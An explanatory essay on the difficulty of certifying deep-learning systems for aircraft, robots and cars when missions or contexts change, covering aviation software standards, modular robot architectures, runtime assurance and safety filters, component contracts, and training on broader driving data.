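# Why deep-learning systems are hard to certify as safe when missions and contexts change

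## What certification asks for and how a trained network differs

A deep-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers want deep-learning systems to drive road vehicles, help fly aircraft and steer robots, and in each of these fields somebody has to decide beforehand whether the system is safe enough to use. In aviation, this decision is called certification, a formal finding by an authority that a system meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. The finding assumes a mission, which is the system's task and what counts as success and as unacceptable harm. It also assumes a context, which is the conditions in which the system does the task, such as terrain, weather, traffic and other people. If either changes after training, safety is hard to judge, because nobody can identify the part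 of a trained network that keeps it safe on a road and inspect it to see whether it will also work in a forest.

Aviation shows the difficulty most clearly, because its authorities have spent decades spelling out what evidence they want from software.

### From hazard to requirement to code

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, summarize the European rules as a single demand that airborne systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. For software, developers usually meet that demand by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the American body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts this route, without making it compulsory, in its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using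 EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

The work starts with a hazard, such as a pilot's lever retracting the landing gear while the aircraft stands on the ground. Engineers turn the hazard into a requirement that the software must ignore a gear-up command while either the left or the right wheel sensor detects weight. They refine this into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and a programmer writes a short conditional statement that checks the two sensor readings. The developer then tests the code, and at the strictest level must show that each condition in the statement affects the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests: no weight on either sensor, weight on the left only, and weight on the right only.

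Records link every step to the next, in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states that the developer must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. A reviewer can work forwards from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, or backwards from the code to find parts that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover maintenance mode that skips the sensor check. Tracing backwards matters a great deal for safety because it is how developers find unintended behaviour.

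How much of this a developer must do depends on what happens if the software fails. A safety assessment of the whole system assigns each piece of software a design assurance level from A to E. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A, where failure could be catastrophic (deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft), 69 for B (hazardous), 62 for C (major), 26 for D (minor, such as a routine change of flight plan) and none for E (no effect on safety). The number falls most between C and D, which matters for neural networks.

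Most ground robots have no such standard. Their developers more often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and context. Developers have more freedom over what counts as evidence in a safety case, but they still have to give a reason to believe a claim such as "the robot slows down near people". In ordinary software, the trace provides that reason.

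### How a network gets its behaviour

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds its inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights, then applies simple fixed functions to the results. The last layer produces the output, such as a steering angle and a brake pressure. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

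Training needs data, a loss function and a rule for updating the weights. For a driving network the data could be a million camera images $x_i$, each paired with what a human driver did at that moment, $y_i$. The loss function measures how far the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$, with weights $\theta$, lies from the driver's action, averaged over all $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

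The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice the program estimates the loss from a small batch of examples at a time and repeats the step a great many times. When the engineers are satisfied with the results on images they had held back, they freeze the weights and install the network. (Some systems go on training in operation. The aviation work on certification mostly leaves them out, and so does the account here.)

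This procedure contains no requirements. If the network brakes for pedestrians, it does so because the driver braked in some of the images and braking there lowered the average. If pedestrians close enough to matter appear in 400 of the million images, those images supply 0.04% of the terms in the sum. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must never break, or may break only below a stated rate, and minimizing an average over examples doesn't impose such a condition. Engineers do give the rare images more weight, but this changes the average without stating the constraint.

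No weight corresponds to a requirement after training, either. Training sets each weight through millions of small adjustments, based on images of pedestrians, empty roads, shadows and parked cars alike, and the same weight then helps compute the output for all of them. A network trained again from a different random start may behave much the same with quite different weights. Older machine-learning models were a little easier to trace. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that experts used to choose the features a model worked from, such as edges, texture or velocity, whereas a deep network forms its own. Researchers do sometimes find units inside a network that respond to something recognisable, but a certification trace would have to show much more, namely that specific weights implement the requirement and that nothing else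 in the network interferes with it.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through DO-178C objective by objective to find where trained networks cause problems. They assume, without proving it, that mapping weights to functions is practically impossible. Under that assumption, the traceability objectives can't be met, and the test-coverage objectives become too easy to meet to be useful. Coverage metrics measure which lines and branches of the code the tests have run. A network's code is a few loops of multiplication and addition with almost no branches, so nearly any input runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked input reached 100% coverage. The developer would therefore meet the objective without learning anything about unintended behaviour, which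 now lies in the weights.

DO-178C allows developers to file things like look-up tables as configuration data, but they must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file. This is feasible for a small table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible if the file holds the weights of a large network.

One proposed scheme allows a neural network to be certified at Level D. Engineers train the network first, then give it to the software team as a finished set of low-level requirements to code as usual. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace or review the network's internals. The argument is sound, and the FAA has since agreed a means of compliance for one Level D network, a cruise-altitude adviser. But the scheme works because the standard requires so little when failures are minor. For functions whose failure could kill someone, the standard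 does set objectives for low-level requirements, and the network still can't meet them.

### The gap that the standards bodies found

The industry had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards for aircraft and cars, and EUROCAE had formed a joint committee on machine learning, which began by checking the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems against the way engineers develop a trained component. SAE published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, on 30 April 2021. EUROCAE announced it a few days later as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* and described it as a gap analysis, meant to establish how and why the existing standards cannot be relied upon. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying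 AI*, in the trade magazine Aviation Week, reported that the standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work in the aerospace industry, summarises the committee's concerns. Besides traceability, the committee worried that gaps in the training data lead to unintended behaviour, and that the usual checks are poor at predicting or detecting it. It also worried that designers and users may be unable to interpret what the network does, and that the network's probabilistic performance figures fit badly with the deterministic systems around it.

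Several of these share an underlying problem with the specification, the statement of correct behaviour precise enough for someone to check. Vidot and colleagues use the example of a runway. No one can write down every way a runway may look across all cameras, weather and light, so engineers collect millions of images and use them to complete the requirement. The data then serve partly as the specification. But if the data define correct behaviour, no one can show that a dataset is bad, because there is nothing to compare it with. Engineers therefore need a separate statement of what the data should contain.

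The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Engineers describe the ODD first and then try to show that their data represent it. This gives them a kind of trace from a description of the world to a dataset, replacing the lost trace from requirement to code, but this trace is still weak. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists defining the operating domain, the ODD of the trained component and the networks inside it, and keeping these traceable to one another, as a key remaining challenge.

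Trained networks fit certification poorly because their logic comes from learnt correlations and not from requirements that a person wrote. Bezzecchi and colleagues make this point, and note that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) similarly quotes a European report to the effect that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical. But it also argues that DO-178C assumes deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, and that a trained network breaks this assumption. A frozen network generally doesn't break it, apart from small numerical differences between machines. An engineer can run the same image a thousand times and get the same answer, and still not know what the answer will be for an image from somewhere else.

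### Three kinds of change

A hypothetical ground robot carries supplies. Engineers trained it on roads, using images paired with a human driver's steering and braking. Its mission is to reach a delivery point without hitting anyone, and its safety constraint is never to exceed walking pace within two metres of a person. Its owners now want to send it through a forest, beside people on foot. An otherwise identical robot runs hand-written, traced software that reads a laser scanner and caps the speed when anything is within two metres.

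The simplest change is to keep the mission, delivering the supplies, but move it to a forest track. The twin's code still does exactly what it did, but an assumption behind it may no longer hold, for example that the ground is flat and the scanner's beam passes at the height of a person's legs. On a slope the beam may go over someone's head. Tracing the software doesn't prevent this danger, but an engineer can follow the trace from the constraint to the scanner, find the assumption and reopen that part of the design.

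The trained robot's weights haven't changed either. On roads it slowed down near people, but it may have learned to respond to the human outline, the stripes of a crossing, or the kerb where pedestrians tend to stand. All of these went together with braking in the training images, so road tests cannot separate them. The forest has no kerbs, so a robot that relied on them might not slow down there. This difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. Engineers have no list of the network's assumptions to check, and the practical way to find out which ones it relied on is to test it in the forest.

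A new mission in the same context poses a different problem. The robot might stay on its road but have to accompany a group of walkers instead of driving to an address. For the twin, this means a new requirement, such as staying within four metres of the group's leader. The engineers can compare it with the two-metre constraint, see on paper that the two are compatible, and find the code that each affects. The trained robot learned both to drive to a destination and to keep clear of people from a single loss, and it has no separate place for the new instruction unless the engineers built an input for it. The camera images may look much as they did in training, but the network can still do the wrong thing because the correct behaviour has changed.

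The system itself may also change. For ordinary software, the FAA's circular sets out a procedure for programs approved under earlier versions of the standard. The original approval may stand if the software is unmodified, its service history is acceptable, and its level is high enough for the new installation. If the developer modifies the software, a change impact analysis must establish what the change affects and what the developer has to verify again. Traces limit how much that analysis has to cover. Retraining the robot on forest footage can change every weight, in which case the analysis would identify the whole network as changed. Fitting a new camera leaves the weights unchanged but alters every input.

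The forest job changes the setting from kerbs to trees and the mission from delivery to keeping company, both at once. The engineers' natural response is to retrain the network, but that replaces the one they had tested.

People working on this problem have proposed four broad approaches. One is to build safety into the structure around the network, on the view that adaptation is a matter of architecture. The others are to train on more and broader data so that fewer contexts are new, to prove properties of the network itself, and to approve a fixed system for a bounded domain and keep it there. Which approach looks best depends on whether engineers can add a safety constraint to a trained network and expect it to last, and on how much performance a network loses in contexts it was not trained for. It also depends on whether monitors and safety filters, which watch a network and correct its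 actions, still work when the context changes, and on how much of the old safety evidence still counts after a change.

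## Building safety into the structure around the network

Engineers who can't find a safety constraint inside a trained network can put one outside it, in a component that one person writes and another can check. Ethan Stump, a roboticist at the US Army Research Laboratory, argued for this in *How the U.S. Army Is Turning Robots Into Team Players*, a 2021 IEEE Spectrum article by Evan Ackerman. Stump said there is no clear way to make a deep-learning system verifiably safe. He argued that constraints are hard to add because nobody knows where the existing ones came from, which makes it hard to deal with a change of mission or context. He saw this as a question of architecture rather than data.

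Suppose the owners of the supply robot want it to slow to walking pace within three metres of a person instead of two. In the hand-written version of its software, an engineer would change one number, but the trained network has no such number to change. The engineers could record new drives with the wider gap and retrain the network, but they would then have to test it again, and repeat the whole process at the next change of mission. If a separate component measures the distance and caps the speed, they can set the number there.

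Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, reached a similar conclusion from learning theory. They point out that training offers statistical guarantees at best, which apply to the network's behaviour in aggregate and not to its answer for a particular image. These guarantees also usually assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which is rarely true for a robot outdoors. Roy and colleagues therefore regard them as statements about robustness rather than safety, and hold that engineers need some external structure around the learner to ensure safety.

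A safety constraint may itself be a rate, such as a maximum number of collisions per million hours, so a statistical guarantee could in principle meet it. The bigger problem is that the guarantee assumes the distribution of operating conditions will stay the same. A collision rate that engineers estimated on roads no longer applies once the robot leaves the road.

Neither source argues against learning, and Stump told AUSA, the Association of the United States Army, that robots will learn very complicated manoeuvres simply from demonstration. His proposal is about where to put the learned parts of a system and what to put around them. In Ackerman's account, modules higher up in the system can use techniques that are easier to verify or explain, and can step in to protect the whole system from unpredictable behaviour lower down.

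### The Army laboratory's robots

Stump's laboratory had built robots this way. They are modular systems, made of separate parts with defined interfaces, and only some of the parts are learned. In an end-to-end system, by contrast, one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, turns sensor data into actions. The Army paid for much of the laboratory's work through a ten-year alliance, begun in 2010, with universities and companies.

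One result was RoMan, a tracked robot with two arms that clears debris from roads. *Human-Scale Mobile Manipulation Using RoMan* (Kessens, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways the robot recognises objects. In the first, neural networks find an object in a colour image and locate labelled points on it, which the software uses to calculate the object's position and orientation. In the second, the software searches by rendering the object in many possible positions, counting the points where each rendering differs from the depth camera's data, and keeping the position with the lowest count. According to Ackerman, the search method only works if engineers know beforehand which objects the robot will look for, but it needs just one model of each and works better when an object is partly hidden or upside down. Both methods produce the same kind of output, so the laboratory could run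 them side by side and compare them.

A behaviour tree sits above perception. It is a written plan that fixes which action RoMan tries next. If the robot fails to lift a branch, the tree switches to dragging it. Most actions repeat until they succeed, but engineers can set an action that might damage the robot to run only once. Below the tree, the component that moves the base while the robot holds an object reads the force at the wrist. If the force passes a set threshold, the component halts the base and returns a specific error. The threshold protects the arm whether a network misjudged the branch or a person chose the wrong one, and an engineer can adjust it without changing any trained weights.

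In one trial task, RoMan had to open a container and take out a bag, and it did so without help in 56% of 25 runs with the container in its usual place. Kessens and colleagues could break the performance down by module: the search-based perception succeeded 99% of the time, the grasp planner 95%, and the lid-opening planner 73%. With this structure, they could see which part to work on and replace it without disturbing the rest of the tree. An end-to-end network with the same overall score would have given them much less information about what to fix.

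But the trials also revealed faults that no single module caused. Vibration shifted the camera's mounting, which slightly misaligned the camera with the arm and made grasping less reliable. The robot could not detect the drift, so the engineers recalibrated it at regular intervals. With the container square to the robot, 13 of 15 attempts to open it succeeded, but only 5 of 13 did when the engineers turned it five degrees anticlockwise. Modular software can be as brittle as a network when something outside a module changes. The trials also did not test safety around people, since the force limit and the run-once mark protect the machine.

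Other robots from the same programme changed their behaviour with the context. The U.S. Army's *Army research tackles tough terrain for Soldier-robot teams* (2019) describes a wheeled robot that would move in a socially compliant way when it perceived pedestrians and switch to moving covertly when it perceived a danger such as a weapon. People can read the rule for switching, but the rule relies on learned perception, so the robot would not respond to a weapon that the network failed to recognise.

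The laboratory taught such behaviours by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write down the reward and the robot searches for actions that earn it. Here a soldier drives the robot and the software works out what reward would make that driving sensible. In the simplest version, the software lists features of a route $\tau$, such as the metres of road and of grass, in a vector $f(\tau)$, and gives each feature a weight $w$. The maximum-entropy method, which the laboratory used, treats routes with a higher total as exponentially more likely:

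$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\big(w \cdot f(\tau)\big)$$

The software adjusts the weights until the routes it expects contain, on average, as much of each feature as the soldier's routes did.

Suppose the weights are −0.2 per metre of road and −1 per metre of grass. A 30-metre route by road then scores −6 and a 10-metre short cut over grass scores −10, so the model makes the road about 55 times as likely as the grass. A soldier who wants to stay out of sight takes over and steers across the grass a few times. If the update moves the road's weight to −0.5, the road route scores −15, and the grass becomes about 150 times as likely as the road. Since only a few weights have to change, a few demonstrations can be enough. Maggie Wigness, a computer scientist at the laboratory, said in AFCEA's *Technologies Come Together for Army Robots* that a handful of teleoperated drives were enough to model a behaviour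 such as keeping to the edge of a road. Her colleagues also gave a robot deliberately bad instructions, then corrected it by hand and saw it adapt at once.

This is the kind of adaptation Stump had in mind, and the part that changes is small enough to inspect. But a learned reward isn't a safety constraint. If passing too close to a person loses 20 points and the detour loses 25, the best-scoring route passes too close. A limit that must hold regardless of the score has to be enforced by another component. Ufuk Topcu's group at the University of Texas at Austin has worked with the Army on combining learned rewards with such limits. According to MilitarySpot, the aim is a robot that learns from demonstrations, with assurance that it follows the tactical procedures for crossing a danger area.

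Stuart Young, who ran the alliance, told AFCEA that the combined system fundamentally works but that "there is still a lot of brittleness" in it. He also said the researchers had first aimed for a single grand cognitive architecture and found it too difficult.

The laboratory has since put larger models on its robots. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) announces that researchers have combined generative AI with robots that assess battle damage, so that soldiers and robots can exchange information in ordinary language. It also reports that vehicles can now drive themselves through dense vegetation at operational speeds. A related programme is building tools that let soldiers see when and why an autonomous system deviates, then correct it through human-guided learning. The Army gives no safety figures for this work. Generative models make it easier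 to give a robot a new mission, so robots will get new missions more often, and it becomes more important to know what stays fixed when the mission changes.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The Army's robots are an example of a general way to organise a system, but a force threshold on one joint is far from proof that a vehicle stays safe. Control engineers come closer with a family of designs called runtime assurance, in which a simpler, checked component monitors a complex one during operation and overrides it when needed.

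The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a lower-performing one that is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks the system's state many times a second, and a switch selects which controller's command reaches the motors. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had new control laws backed by simpler ones derived from the older 747.

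The design depends on switching early enough. It's no use calling on the backup once the robot is a metre from a person and moving fast. Engineers therefore work out a recovery region $R$, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. At each step $k$ the system is in some state $x_k$, and the complex controller proposes a command $u_k$. The monitor lets the command through only if the next state will still lie in the region, for every disturbance $d$ (a gust, a bump) up to an assumed size:

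$$F(x_k, u_k, d) \in R \quad \text{for all } d \in D$$

Here $F$ is a model of how the machine moves. If the check fails, the switch hands control to the backup, which by design keeps the state inside $R$. By induction, the system never leaves $R$, because it starts there and each step ends there, whichever controller takes it. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it holds even if that controller is a deep network that has just been retrained.

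For example, the supply robot's backup only brakes in a straight line. At speed $v$ and with deceleration $a$, the robot needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so the recovery region contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is further away than that. At 5 m/s, it needs 3.1 m on dry ground, where it can brake at 4 m/s², and 8.3 m on wet ground, where it can brake at only 1.5 m/s². If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another half-metre before the next check, so the switch should act when the obstacle is about 3.6 m away on dry ground and 8.8 m away on wet ground.

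The rule is the same in both cases except for one visible number. An engineer who takes the robot into the forest can measure its braking on mud with a series of hard stops and enter the result. Nobody has to retrain the network or wonder whether it saw enough wet roads. Supporters claim this as the approach's main advantage, and they are right for constraints like this one.

Somebody still has to notice when the ground is wet and lower the braking deceleration the robot assumes. If it stays at 4 m/s² in the rain, the robot begins to brake 3.1 m from a person and reaches them at about 4 m/s. Setting it permanently to 1.5 m/s² avoids this, but the robot then stops for anyone within 8.3 m even on dry ground and may make little progress beside a group of walkers. Engineers can have the robot estimate the grip as it drives, but safety then depends on that estimate, and they need evidence of how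 well such estimates and monitors work in a new context.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch is abrupt. The network has full control until the last safe moment, and then the backup brakes as hard as it can. A safety filter is a gentler form of runtime assurance that changes a proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system within safe limits.

Many safety filters rest on a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017), with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as examples. Engineers first write a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the braking robot, with an obstacle at distance $d$, a suitable choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

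$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The filter then requires that $h$ never fall too fast:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. When the system is far from the limit, $h$ may shrink quickly. The permitted rate of shrinking approaches zero as $h$ does, so a system that starts on the safe side never crosses the limit. At each moment the filter takes the network's proposed action $u_{\text{net}}$ and finds the closest action $u$ that meets the condition, by minimising $\|u - u_{\text{net}}\|^2$. For many machines this optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

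For the robot, the condition reduces to an upper limit on acceleration:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second and the robot moving at 5 m/s, the limit works out as follows.

| Obstacle at | Ground | Distance left over, $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | dry | 6.9 m | +1.5 m/s² |
| 5 m | dry | 1.9 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | wet | 1.7 m | −1.0 m/s² |
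| 5 m | wet | −3.3 m | none is safe |

If the network proposes to hold its speed with an obstacle 10 m ahead on dry ground, the filter passes the command unchanged. At 5 m, it replaces the command with moderate braking, unless the network was already braking harder. On wet ground, it starts to intervene at a greater distance. The last row shows a state that the filter should never have allowed, in which even full braking wouldn't prevent a collision. The guarantee doesn't cover a system that starts outside its safe limits, for example because a person steps out from behind a tree.

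The formula is simple because the robot moves along a line and full braking always satisfies the condition while $h$ is positive. In general, engineers must find a function for which some action within the machine's real limits always satisfies the condition, and this can be very hard for an aircraft in flight or a robot arm among clutter. They also need a model of the machine's motion accurate enough for the calculation to be meaningful. The filter can be checked because engineers did this work beforehand, and they may have to repeat it for a new machine or a new kind of constraint.

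### Contracts between the parts

The monitor and the filter both rely on the distance $d$ being correct. In the supply robot, $d$ comes from the perception system, which is probably a trained network. If the network misses a person, the filter computes a value of $h$ well within the safe range and lets the robot keep driving. The robot can then hit the person even though the filter's calculation is correct.

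Engineers deal with this dependence by writing contracts between components. A contract has an assumption, which is what a component needs from its surroundings, and a guarantee, which is what it delivers if the assumption holds. *Contracts for System Design* (2018), by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, gives a general theory of these contracts. To connect two components, an engineer checks that one's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. If every connection passes this check, the system has the property that the chain of contracts implies, and engineers don't have to analyse all the components at once.

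The robot's perception contract might guarantee that, in daylight, the system reports every standing person within 10 m, within 0.2 seconds and with an error of at most half a metre. The filter relies on this guarantee and on a minimum braking strength. At 5 m/s, the robot travels 1 m before the report arrives. Adding half a metre for the error and 8.3 m for stopping on wet ground gives 9.8 m, which is just within the 10 m range, so the contracts are compatible. If undergrowth in the forest reduces the guaranteed range to 6 m, they are no longer compatible unless the robot's speed is capped at 3.7 m/s or it is fitted with a better sensor.

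The same check applies when engineers replace a part. A new perception module can replace the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, whatever is inside it. RoMan's drifting camera shows what can happen when nobody monitors a contract. The grasp planner needed positions from the camera and the arm to match, and no component reported when they no longer did. Moving a learned behaviour to another machine raises similar questions. Wigness told R&D World that larger vehicles would have new viewpoints and manoeuvre differently, whereas the laboratory had so far tested on a small robot with a low field of view. Even if the learned reward suits the larger vehicle, engineers would need to recheck the assumptions about what the camera sees.

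Contracts can't make the perception guarantee true. Engineers can't derive "reports every standing person within 10 m" from a network's weights, for the same reasons that traceability fails, so the evidence for it has to come from tests and is statistical. The architecture moves the problem without removing it, but the new problem is easier to handle. Engineers could state almost nothing about the original network, which turned images into steering and braking. They now have one claim about detecting people, with a range, a delay and an error, which they can test in a forest before anybody walks beside the robot. The value of this depends on how many of the important claims they can write in that form.

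### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Researchers have tried these ideas together on a realistic aviation system. Boeing supplied the experimental system, which steers an aircraft along a runway, for Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network uses images from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

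The network by itself was not safe enough. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran the system in a flight simulator while varying conditions such as the weather and the time of day. In some cases the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and in some it left the runway.

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), by Cofer, Amundson and colleagues from Collins Aerospace, Boeing and other organisations, describes a safety structure built around a neural network. The structure follows ASTM F3269-17, an existing standard for bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Much as in Simplex, monitors watch the complex function, and a switch passes control to a simpler recovery function if a safety limit is at risk. The team used several kinds of monitor,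 so that conditions that mislead one need not mislead the others. Software generated the most critical components from formal specifications, which gives those components the link from requirement to code that the network lacks. In the demonstration, the structure kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective.

This is good evidence that a constraint outside the network can hold when the network fails. It is weaker evidence about changes of context, because a runway is flat, marked and surveyed, the mission stayed the same, and an aircraft on the ground can nearly always brake to a stop. The supply robot can also stop safely in most places, but not halfway across a stream or in the path of a vehicle behind it. An aircraft in the air can't stop, so its designers must find a recovery manoeuvre that works from wherever the network has taken it.

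Some roboticists doubt that a final check of this kind is enough for robots that take open-ended instructions. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, Alexander Robey says that shutting down at predefined limits often sufficed in the past because engineers could foresee most of the risks. His co-author Hamed Hassani argues that the whole system needs safeguards, from the rules that shape a robot's decisions to the checks that monitor its behaviour, rather than a single guardrail at the end. This objection applies more to a lone safety filter than to building safety into the architecture, and a design like the Army's, with its hierarchy of modules, partly answers it.

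A harder problem is that engineers must write the constraint in terms of something the robot can measure. They can do this for a stopping distance. But when the supply robot's mission changes from delivering boxes to walking with a group, its owners may also want it to avoid crowding a tired walker or blocking the path of somebody who needs to turn back. A person would understand these requirements at once, but nobody has a formula for $h$ that captures them. The engineers would have to use a substitute, such as a minimum distance from every walker, or rely on what the network learned from its data.

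## Training on more and broader data

A person steering the supply robot by hand would avoid crowding a tired walker without needing a formula, and a network could learn this behaviour from recordings of that driving. Several companies that build self-driving cars think most of driving can be learned this way. They see a change of context mainly as a question of whether the training data covers it. They expect a network trained on enough varied driving to handle a new city better than a hand-designed structure would, and if it does badly somewhere, they think engineers should train it on more data from similar places.

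Alex Kendall, who founded the British company Wayve in 2017 to build end-to-end driving systems, believes that neural networks can learn from diverse data to handle situations they haven't seen before. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he argues that every drive brings something new. That day, the car had met a road worker unrolling something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing, and had to judge whether it could pass without giving way. No dataset contains every such scene and no programmer foresees them all, so a safe system has to generalise.

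### Why a learned system might adapt better

Hand-written rules tend to fail in cases that engineers didn't foresee. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), describes a car that comes to a large puddle. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, even though the lane is visibly clear and going around is better. An engineer could add an exception for puddles, but would then need another for Elluswamy's next example, a group of chickens crossing the road with one lagging behind. He thinks driving is full of these small value judgements and that people shouldn't try to code them. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes his alternative, which is to train on human driving so that the robots learn "values that are aligned with what humans value". Human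 drivers also speed and follow too closely, so someone still has to choose which driving to copy.

The objection to interfaces is more general. Suppose the supply robot's perception module turns an image $x$ into a list $z = g(x)$ of people, with their positions and speeds, and a planner chooses the action $p(z)$. If two images produce the same list, the robot has to do the same thing in both:

$$g(x_1) = g(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p(g(x_1)) = p(g(x_2))$$

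A walker 6 m ahead of a robot may have stopped to let it past, or may have stopped to tie a boot and be about to stand up into its path. An object list records either one as a stationary person at 6 m. Engineers can add posture to the list once somebody thinks of it, but an end-to-end network passes thousands of numbers between its layers, and nobody has to choose their meanings beforehand. In one of Elluswamy's clips, a car ahead of a Tesla loses grip and starts to slide out of the Tesla's path. The Tesla slows at once, before the other car hits a barrier and comes back across the road. A planner given only the car's position and velocity would have predicted that it would keep moving out of the way.

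This is an advantage, but it has a drawback, because engineers relied on the short list of people to write a contract for perception and test it.

Training everything together also changes what perception learns. If the perception module has weights $\phi$ and the planner outputs an action $u$, the training program can trace an error in the action back through both:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}$$

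The middle factor measures how strongly the action depends on each part of the perception output. It is close to zero for a car parked across a field and large for a person stepping off the kerb, so training corrects perception mostly where mistakes would affect the driving. If the perception module were trained separately on its position errors, a half-metre error would count equally in both cases unless engineers weighted the errors by hand.

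For a change of context, the most important effect of broad data is on the network's hidden assumptions. The supply robot may have learned to slow down for kerbs instead of people, because the two always appeared together in its road images. If engineers add 50,000 images from farm tracks and car parks, where drivers slowed for people and there were no kerbs, relying on kerbs will produce errors on those images. Training then moves the weights away from that reliance, and the engineers don't need to know it existed.

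*A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post critical of Tesla's approach, gives a similar example of what researchers call causal confusion. A network may learn to brake because the brake lights ahead come on, when the human driver was braking for a red light further along. Elluswamy accepts that this is hard to avoid. He estimates that the network must reduce about two billion small pieces of input to two outputs, steering and acceleration, without learning to brake for shaking branches. More data removes the shortcuts it contradicts, but any shortcut that works throughout the training set survives, however large the set is, and may first fail in the forest.

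Broad pretraining may also supply knowledge that no single mission's recordings contain. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle on fire. If the lane beside it is clear, a system that only looks for free space would drive past. Waymo's cars rarely encounter burning vehicles, but Google's general-purpose model Gemini has learned about fire from its much broader training data. A part of Waymo's system trained with Gemini can therefore signal that the car should turn round.

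### Moving a network to a new place

To adapt a network, engineers usually start with one pretrained on their largest and most varied dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing the same training procedure on examples from the new setting. Since the pretrained network can already distinguish people, vehicles and drivable ground, it only has to learn what is different. The supply robot's engineers would record people driving it through the forest beside walkers and train on those recordings, perhaps mixing in some of the old road data to preserve the network's earlier skills. It is uncertain whether the robot would also stay cautious around people.

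*Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, a company release published in Automotive World, reports that Wayve's system approached its British level of performance in the US after training on 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks. Its first results in Germany were three times as good as its first results in the US. On a new type of vehicle, 100 hours of data improved performance eightfold. Training on British, American and German data together also gave better results in every region than training on local data alone. This is the best evidence here for the coverage argument, because it means that data from one country can improve driving in another. But these are the company's own figures, and ratios don't show absolute error rates. An eightfold improvement could mean going from eight errors an hour to one, or from eight a year to one.

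Kendall told Sequoia Capital that some skills transferred between countries much better than others. By Wayve's measures, safety and smoothness were almost the same in every country, while navigation, road signs and local rules took more learning. Turning right at a red light is often legal in the United States but generally illegal in Germany, so a network trained on American driving could break the law at a German junction that closely resembles those in its training data.

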